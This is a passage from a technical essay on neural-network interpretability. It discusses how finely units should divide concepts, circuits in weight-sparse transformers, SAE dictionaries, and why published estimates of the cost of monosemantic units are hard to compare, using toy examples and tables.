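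The averages over five trained networks are less clear. The table gives "fuzziness", which measures how plausible the wrong classes are according to the classifier's output, so lower is better. The threshold method includes a class in the set if its own probability is high enough. The adaptive method adds up probabilities from the most likely class downwards, which makes it more sensitive to small false activations.

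| How the number was chosen | Concepts per unit | Fuzziness, threshold | Fuzziness, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 1.31 | 3.82 |
| Simpler method | 2 | 1.15 | 2.71 |
| Simpler method | 3 | 1.21 | 2.68 |
| MonoQPM, elbow rule | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.72 |
| MonoQPM, BIC | 2.64 | 1.18 | 2.69 |
| MonoQPM, HQIC | 3.05 | 1.17 | 2.73 |
| MonoQPM, AIC | 3.74 | 1.17 | 2.70 |

HQIC and AIC are formulas like BIC with smaller penalties, and the elbow rule stops adding clusters when the fit stops improving quickly. The first split brings a large gain on both measures. After that, MonoQPM performs about equally well with two concepts per unit and with nearly four. Efficiency is good evidence that these units have more than one meaning, but poor evidence of how many. Norrenbrock and colleagues think the better methods all split the same few important units and differ only in splits that have little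 effect.

There is some reason to think the optimum is a property of the network. MonoQPM separated birds from cars perfectly in all three architectures for which the team reports this test, although nobody had labelled the photographs as birds or cars. The clusters come from the network's internal activations. The team defends this approach with the example of a unit that fires on black and on brown. They argue that the useful question is whether the network predicts better when the two colours are separate, even though people might be content to call the unit "dark".

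That question can't be answered without a task, however. If no two classes differed in being black or brown, separating the colours could not make any prediction set smaller, even if the network represented them quite differently. The third step of the method also depends on classes, because it looks for a line that separates images of different classes. For a network trained on bird species, those classes are a concept set that people supplied, like the list for a concept bottleneck. The optimum on the mixed photographs was probably two because the researchers mixed two datasets with almost nothing in common.

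The number of concepts per unit also depends on choices unrelated to the network's concepts or the task. Units tend to divide into more concepts when the designer assigns each unit more classes. When BIC was used to choose the number, the average was 4.9 concepts per unit on ImageNet and 2.4 to 2.6 on the smaller datasets. This difference may be due to ImageNet's larger number of classes, but it may also be due to the amount of data. BIC's penalty for adding a cluster grows with the logarithm of the number of images, while the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of images. With a hundred times as many images, a difference that was previously too small can therefore justify its own cluster.

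More clusters don't always make a finer model, either. In one unit for birds and cars, BIC selected three clusters, but two of them had the same classes, so the classifier used the unit as if it had only two. The best number of clusters therefore depends on the network, the classes, the number of units and the data. It can still be useful for a classifier whose classes won't change.

### Training for small circuits

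A language model has no short list of classes that could determine what each unit should mean. Gao and colleagues instead trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, limiting the connections between units without setting a target for each unit's meaning. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They begin with nearly all the weights and gradually reduce the number, usually over the first half of training. When each unit can read from and write to only a few others, the network is less able to spread a concept across many units.

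"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses circuit size to measure how interpretable its networks are. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that can do a task without the rest of the network. Each task is a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the network must choose ".add" or "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find a circuit, they give every unit a switch. Switching a unit off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. They then train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few units on as possible. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. As a check, they switch off the circuit and leave everything else on, which severely damages performance on the task.

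Making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. The team had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

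One of the team's later posts, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits. In one attempt to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the team trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. This suggests that the ordinary model represents the same distinction, although not in one unit.

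### What the choice of task decides

Small circuits seem to offer a way around granularity, since nobody has to decide how many meanings a unit may have. For example, the quotation-mark circuit has only 12 parts and 9 connections. To find the mark, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) uses a unit that detects opening quotation marks. To identify the mark's type, it uses another unit that separates double marks from single ones. The circuit needs both the coarse concept of an opening quotation mark and the finer distinction between types.

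But the task required the model to distinguish between types of mark, because its examples differ only in that respect. If the task were to predict whether any closing mark comes next, researchers could presumably leave out the unit for the type, and the same model would seem to work at a coarser level. Gao and colleagues can also make their circuits as accurate as they like by including more connections, so which distinctions are necessary depends on the target loss.

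The size of a circuit also doesn't measure how much information each unit carries. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, one unit represents the depth of a list by the strength of its activation. Another unit takes three values, for positions outside a list, inside one list and inside a list within a list. We could say it has one meaning, "depth", or three. Separate units for the three cases would make the circuit larger, so measuring by size favours one unit with several levels.

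Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every unit in a circuit to take only two values and checking whether the circuit could still do the task. The results were noisy, but with the total number of weights held constant, circuits in models with more nonzero weights tended to handle this better. Sparser models had smaller circuits, so the two standards conflict, and a designer who aims only for small circuits may get units that are harder to describe as simply present or absent.

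A small circuit also doesn't show that its units are the right ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from SAE latents. If two quite different sets of units both give small circuits, we need a criterion other than size to choose between them.

The search for a small circuit may also create the circuit it finds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on a model trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the same search also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 units, compared with about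 10 units for a circuit that chose between "he" and "she".

Some units also changed meaning when the rest of the network was switched off. In one circuit, a unit detected questions, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Whether this unit was monosemantic therefore depended on whether one looked at the circuit or the full model.

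Another of the post's tests shows how the choice of examples shapes a circuit. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits failed on sentences with two people of the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of them.

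The post attributes the problem to the search, not to the training of sparse models. The search set units that were off to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but, as the post acknowledges, possibly less faithful circuits. Its results therefore don't transfer directly to the circuits in the original work. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes the broader point in its title, and treats weight sparsity as one of the factors that affect what researchers conclude about a circuit.

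The alternative is to examine weights without a specific task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* does this for single weights, using text that resembles the training data as a whole. The method sets a weight to zero, finds the tokens whose predictions change most, and has a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. It then restores the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if the rule covers no more than half the text.

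On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Weight sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation that holds across all the text.

Here too, the rules can vary in granularity, from a general pattern to a list of particular tokens. Under the instructions, rules must cover the affected cases but need not be elegant. A rule that lists two unrelated kinds of text could therefore pass, much as an explanation that lists four topics could score well for a polysemantic neuron.

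Training for small circuits therefore makes the right granularity depend on the tasks, examples and acceptable error we choose. This is some progress, because we can test whether a circuit does a task but not whether a concept is the right size. However, a circuit that is right for the tasks we chose may be wrong for others.

### Four possible targets

These designs suggest four things that a network with readable units could aim for.

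One possible aim is for each unit to match a concept from a human list. People can then check each unit against its label, and a doctor who sees that a model has wrongly detected "red granules" can correct the mistake and get a new answer. This is a large advantage in a field with an established vocabulary, but the best concepts for a task may not be on anybody's list. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite several studies in which networks rely on properties that people don't use, and they suspect that some units that look meaningless have a single meaning we have no word for. A network restricted to our concepts must either lose such properties or represent them in units whose familiar names conceal them.

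Designers could aim for the finest distinctions, since we can group fine units later but can't divide a coarse unit without looking inside the network again. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining polysemantic units in their models might disappear if the models had millions of units, like a large SAE, instead of thousands. But there may be no finest level. A network that represents the time of year as a circle has no smallest unit of time, and a designer who gives it 365 units has chosen to divide the year into days rather than hours. Anthropic argued in 2023 that a network with too few units predicts better when its units have more than one meaning, and this argument also applies to any fixed width. Even if every unit had a single meaning, an explanation that involved thousands of them would be too long to read.

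A network's units could match the distinctions its computation uses, which would avoid both too much splitting and too little. The network would have separate units for single and double quotation marks if it treats them differently, and one unit if it doesn't. This target also allows testable predictions. Gao and colleagues used the circuit for nested brackets to predict that an unmatched bracket in a comment would mislead the model and that very long lists would confuse it. Both predictions were correct, and very long lists also confused ordinary models of similar ability.

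The objection is that whether a network "uses" a distinction depends on which inputs are tested and how large an effect must be to count. A distinction that has no effect in any test may still matter on a new kind of input, as the sentences with two people of the same gender show. There may also be no short description of how a network does a task. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

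A network could have units at several levels of detail, so that a reader can stop at "building" or go on to "school". Matryoshka SAEs do this for dictionaries, and some concept bottlenecks now do it within the network. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), the model computes a first version of each parent concept, uses it to compute the sub-concepts, and then computes the final version of the parent from them. Correcting a sub-concept can therefore change its parent too.

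Unless its design enforces the hierarchy, a network can easily activate a specific concept without the broader one that contains it. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often a parent concept is active when its child is. On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.63 with a moderate limit on active concepts, 0.43 with a tighter one and 0.08 with the tightest. A design that builds in the hierarchy scored 0.84 at the moderate limit, 0.54 at the tighter one and more than double the ordinary score at the tightest. The failure resembles absorption in SAEs, since a model limited to few active concepts keeps "school" and drops "building".

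A hierarchy also has to accommodate combinations such as "blue square", which belongs under both "blue" and "square". A tree allows each concept only one parent, so a tree that splits by color first has to repeat the shape distinctions under every color. Allowing several parents avoids this repetition but makes the structure harder to read, and someone still has to decide how many levels to have.

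The choice between these targets depends mainly on whether the designer knows what the network will do. If a classifier will always sort the same types of blood cells, a list of human concepts is probably the best target, provided it reduces accuracy only slightly. For a general language model, a list would leave out too much, and distinctions can keep getting finer with no clear stopping point. The most defensible target for such a model is a hierarchy whose lowest level consists of distinctions that the computation uses over as wide a range of inputs as possible. People could then name the higher levels and read only as far down as they need to.

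Nobody seems to have trained a language model with this aim. But the weight-sparse model already has a small hierarchy of this kind without being designed to, with one unit for quotation marks in general and another for their type. It would be worth counting how often such pairs occur among its other units and checking whether they become more or less common as the weights get sparser.

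## Why cost estimates are hard to compare

Published estimates of what readable units require range from nothing extra to a thousand times the computing power of an ordinary network. Differences between the networks explain only part of this range. Researchers also hold different things fixed, use different units of measurement, and often don't specify how finely they separate meanings when counting them.

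### Three prices for the same units

The simplest estimate comes from the earlier example by Bricken and colleagues, which has one neuron and four features. The average loss was about 0.82 nats when the neuron fired for feature A alone and 0.69 nats when it fired for both A and B, so giving the neuron one meaning increased the loss by about 0.13 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.

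This increase in loss assumes that A and B are two concepts. Suppose they are a capital L and a lowercase l, and our concept set contains only "the letter L". The neuron that fires for both is then monosemantic and also has the lower loss, so requiring monosemanticity adds no loss, even though the neuron, the data and the training are the same as before.

The unit used to measure cost also matters, as a slightly larger invented example shows. The eight features are the capital and lowercase forms of four letters, which make four natural pairs. All eight are equally common, only one is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. The model has three on/off units, and at most one can fire at a time, so it can distinguish four cases, one for each unit and one in which none fires.

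If each unit fires for a single feature, the model predicts perfectly on three features and guesses among the other five, for an average loss of ⅝ ln 5, or about 1.01. If each unit fires for a pair, the fourth pair is the case in which no unit fires. The model then always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. No other arrangement of the three units does better. The price of having one feature per unit is therefore

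- 0.31 nats, if the model keeps three units
- one extra unit, if the model keeps its loss, because four single-feature units leave a loss of ½ ln 4, which is also 0.69
- nothing, if we count a letter as one concept whatever its case.

An estimate of zero means only that a model with the natural pairs would predict as well as any other model of its size. Training won't necessarily produce those pairs. A unit that fires for a capital L and a lowercase m gives the same loss as one that fires for both forms of L, because all eight features predict different tokens.

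How much monosemantic units raise a model's loss also depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that their argument need not apply to models trained on squared error, and the original example with four features shows why. Suppose the model gives each of the four possible tokens a probability, and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. If the neuron fires for A alone, the error is zero a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the model gives the other three tokens a probability of ⅓ each and the error is ⅔, so the average error is ½. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of ½ each, and the error is also ½. The two arrangements in the example with eight features also tie at ½. Language models train on the logarithmic loss, so a tie in an experiment with squared error is weak evidence that monosemantic units would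 not raise a language model's loss.

### Paying in neurons

Such a tie appears in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features that a random projection had compressed into 64 numbers. Each feature was present in about one input in 64, so an input had about eight features on average. The networks had 1,024 neurons, twice as many as features.

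To score a neuron, the researchers presented each feature on its own at full strength and computed

r = strongest activation / sum of all activations

A neuron that responded to only one feature scored 1, and any neuron that scored above 0.999 counted as monosemantic. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had far more monosemantic neurons than others. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Starting the neurons with negative biases also reliably produced highly monosemantic networks.

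Making the networks more monosemantic did not increase their loss, and on a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation, and a simple attempt to save computation through sparsity raised the loss considerably. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which adjusted the size of the outputs.

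These figures depend on the list of 512 features, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. Suppose we count each feature as three variants that activate its neuron equally. Each neuron that scored 1 now scores ⅓ and fails the test. The list now has 1,536 features, so a network would need at least 512 more neurons to give each its own. Jermyn and colleagues describe their threshold as arbitrary, and it is also strict. A neuron that responds to a second feature 0.2% as strongly as to the first scores 0.998 and counts as polysemantic.

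### Sharing a dimension

Instead of counting neurons, we can measure how much of a layer's space each feature takes up. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this the feature's capacity. Let wᵢ be the vector that a layer assigns to feature i. The feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator adds the interference from every other feature. If a feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others, its capacity is 1, and it has a whole dimension to itself. A feature that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

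In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

If we replace a feature with a capacity of 1 on our list with three variants that the layer represents by the same vector, the denominator for each variant contains three equal terms instead of one, so each variant has a capacity of ⅓. A researcher using the first list would report one feature with its own dimension, while a researcher using the second would report three features sharing one dimension, even though the weights are the same.

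Counting one feature as several can also change the capacities calculated for other features. If we replace the first of the three arrows with three identical variants, the capacity of each of the other two features falls from ⅔ to ½. Scherlis and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each entry of the input as one feature, which fixes the list of features in advance, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

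The entropy-based count from Bereska and colleagues, described earlier, gives a different result for the same change. They interpret it as the number of neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference. Dividing it by the actual number of neurons gives the number of features per neuron. If every latent splits into three equally active ones, the entropy rises by ln 3 and the count triples, so by this measure the layer needs three times as many neurons. In the capacity example, however, the three variants still use one dimension in total.

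If we know how the loss depends on capacity, we can value extra capacity by how much it reduces the loss. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a toy network that estimates a weighted sum of the squares of many features with only a few neurons. The best solution gives the most important features a whole dimension each and ignores the least important. The features in between share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a small increase for any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount.

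Consider six independent and equally important features and three neurons. If three features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest, half of the variance in the correct answer remains unexplained. If all six share the space equally, their formulas give an unexplained share of

2 / (k + 1)

where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is present on a share p of inputs, with a fixed size and a random sign, k is 1/p. When each feature is present on a third of inputs, both solutions leave half the variance unexplained, and the price of giving each neuron one feature is zero. When each is present on a ninth, sharing leaves only 20% unexplained, so the price is 30 percentage points.

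Narrower features are rarer, since any particular kind of base64 is less common than base64 as a whole. The toy network therefore suggests that the cost rises as we split features more finely, even if the number of neurons grows in proportion. However, the exact figures would not carry over, because variants of a single concept are rarely independent.

### The cost of a description

SAEs seem to show the opposite, with a cost that falls as the units become finer. To measure it, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and record how much worse the network predicts text. They often compare this with the damage from removing the activations altogether:

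share not recovered = (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with activations removed − normal loss)

Leask and colleagues report these results for their eight GPT-2 dictionaries. They removed the activations either by setting them to zero or by replacing them with their average.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Not recovered, compared with zero | Not recovered, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
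| 768 | 35.2 | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Every row uses the same GPT-2 network, so its weights and its own loss don't change. The figures measure how much a description of one layer leaves out, whereas the 0.13 nats in the one-neuron example measure how much worse the model itself predicts because of how it was trained.

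This difference also explains why the two costs move in opposite directions as meanings become finer. The letters example still has only three units, so they can't represent everything. A dictionary gets more latents, and the stitching experiments showed that some of these represent things the smaller dictionary missed.

The larger dictionaries can also need more bits to describe a token. With 7 bits for each strength, the formula from *Interpretability as Compression* gives a maximum of 584 bits per token for the smallest dictionary and 1,035 for the largest. The largest also has 128 times as many latents to interpret.

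The percentages also don't measure how many meanings a latent has. A large dictionary full of "blue square" latents could recover nearly all of the loss, and so could one with separate latents for blue and square if enough of them were active. Some of the improvement at the top of the table may come from the rise in L0 from 35 to 42. Beyond 3,072 latents, L0 hardly changes, so it can't explain the fall from 4.5% to 2.0%.

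In the two columns of percentages, "8.5% not recovered" could describe a dictionary with 768 latents or one with 1,536, depending on how the researchers removed the activations. Replacing activations with their average does less damage than setting them to zero, so the same error is a larger share of the damage when the average is used.

### Published estimates side by side

Another estimate comes from changing how neurons respond. In an ordinary layer, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a function, SoLU, that makes each output depend on the other neurons' inputs too. It multiplies each input x by the exponential of x divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the layer's inputs. Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay almost the same, but inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 all shrink to ¼. SoLU therefore largely preserves a feature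 carried by one neuron but weakens a feature spread over many.

With this change alone, language models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, restored the lost performance. In blinded tests, people could then quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

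The extra normalisation step thus seems to eliminate the loss in performance, but Elhage and colleagues found evidence that it also restores some features that SoLU had suppressed. SoLU weakens features that are spread over many neurons, and the normalisation strengthens them again. They judged the neurons before the normalisation, where such features are hard to see. The neurons that people could explain may therefore have become clearer partly because other features had become harder to find.

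The table compares this estimate with the others.

| Study | Held fixed | What counted as one meaning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one neuron | One on/off neuron | One of four given features | 0.13 nats |
| Jermyn and colleagues | 1,024 neurons and the task | One of 512 given features, with a score above 0.999 | No added squared error, but twice as many neurons as features |
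| Elhage and colleagues, SoLU | Model size | A clear explanation that a person finds quickly | Performance of a model 30–50% smaller, or no loss with the extra step |
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models | Comparable capability | No set standard; circuit size on 20 tasks instead | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | A trained classifier | One cluster of images within a unit | At most 0.01 added log loss on four datasets, for one architecture |
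| Leask and colleagues | A trained GPT-2 and the sparsity penalty | One latent, however many concepts it covers | 2.0% to 8.5% of loss not recovered, compared with zero |

Even in a common unit, these estimates are hard to compare because the two methods have different benefits. If a SoLU model without the extra step performs like an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, it needs about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters for the same performance, compared with a factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models. However, SoLU gives more neurons that people can explain at a glance, while weight sparsity gives small circuits, and neither study applied the other's test.

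The compute factor for weight-sparse models is also partly due to chips that are poorly suited to sparse weights and a current training method that leaves many neurons that never fire. Better engineering could reduce the factor without making any unit more or less monosemantic.

The standards for what counts as one meaning are just as hard to reconcile. A person looking for a quick explanation might accept "base64" as the single meaning of a neuron that fires on letters, digits and encoded text. The same neuron would not count as monosemantic under the score used in the toy networks if the feature list had a separate entry for each. Cost estimates will usually be lower under the looser standard, because more units meet it without any change to the network.

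Results also depend on which parts of the network researchers count. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines whether each weight, rather than each neuron, has a short explanation, and treats weights of zero as trivially interpretable. In a model where one weight in a thousand is nonzero, including the zeros would put the interpretable share at 99.9% even if nobody could explain a single nonzero weight. The share of nonzero weights with an explanation is more informative, but neither share can be compared with a share of neurons.

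### What a comparable estimate would state

To make an estimate comparable with others, researchers would first specify the set of concepts and the rule for deciding whether a unit has one meaning. They also have to specify how the rule treats weak activations and whether a unit that fires on only part of a concept passes. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the right estimate in the letters example is 0.31 nats or zero.

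Researchers also need to report the network's width and, for an SAE, the dictionary size. The table below covers the letters example at different widths, assuming at most one unit can fire. The last two columns show how much the loss rises when each unit is limited to one pair, or to one feature.

| Units | Lowest possible loss | Added by one pair per unit | Added by one feature per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
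| 1 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

With a single unit, the price at the level of pairs is 0.13, because the four letters replace the four features in the original example. At the level of single features, the price rises slightly and then falls to zero at six units. A study that reported only one cell of this table could support almost any conclusion about whether monosemantic units have a high price.

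L0 affects the estimate because limiting how many units can fire restricts the polysemantic alternative. If all three units can fire together, they have eight combinations, one for each feature, so the model can predict perfectly with each unit firing for four features. Compared with this solution, restricting each unit to one feature raises the loss by 1.01 nats, and restricting each to one pair raises it by 0.69. When only one unit can fire at a time, the corresponding increases are 0.31 and zero.

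Studies should report the loss in nats, alongside the ordinary network's loss. A percentage of loss recovered doesn't show which baseline was used, and "equivalent to a smaller model" depends on how quickly performance improves with size in a particular model family. If a study describes a network with an SAE, it should report the network's own loss separately from the loss with the reconstruction in place. Studies that train a new network should also state how much compute they used, since more compute can hide a drop in performance.

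Finally, an estimate should cover several levels of detail. Norrenbrock and colleagues come closest, measuring a classifier as they divide its units into more concepts. On bird photographs, their simpler method raised the log loss from 0.69 with undivided units to 0.78 with an average of three concepts per unit. Their more careful method left it at 0.69 with 2.58 concepts per unit. The change in loss therefore depends on the method of division as well as on the number of concepts.

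First letters would again be a practical place to start with a language model. Researchers could count capital and lowercase forms separately, combine them, or group the letters into vowels and consonants. They would train networks of several widths with varying pressure towards monosemantic units, then plot the loss against the share of letter units that pass at each level. Changing the level requires no further training, so they could use the same networks for all three curves.
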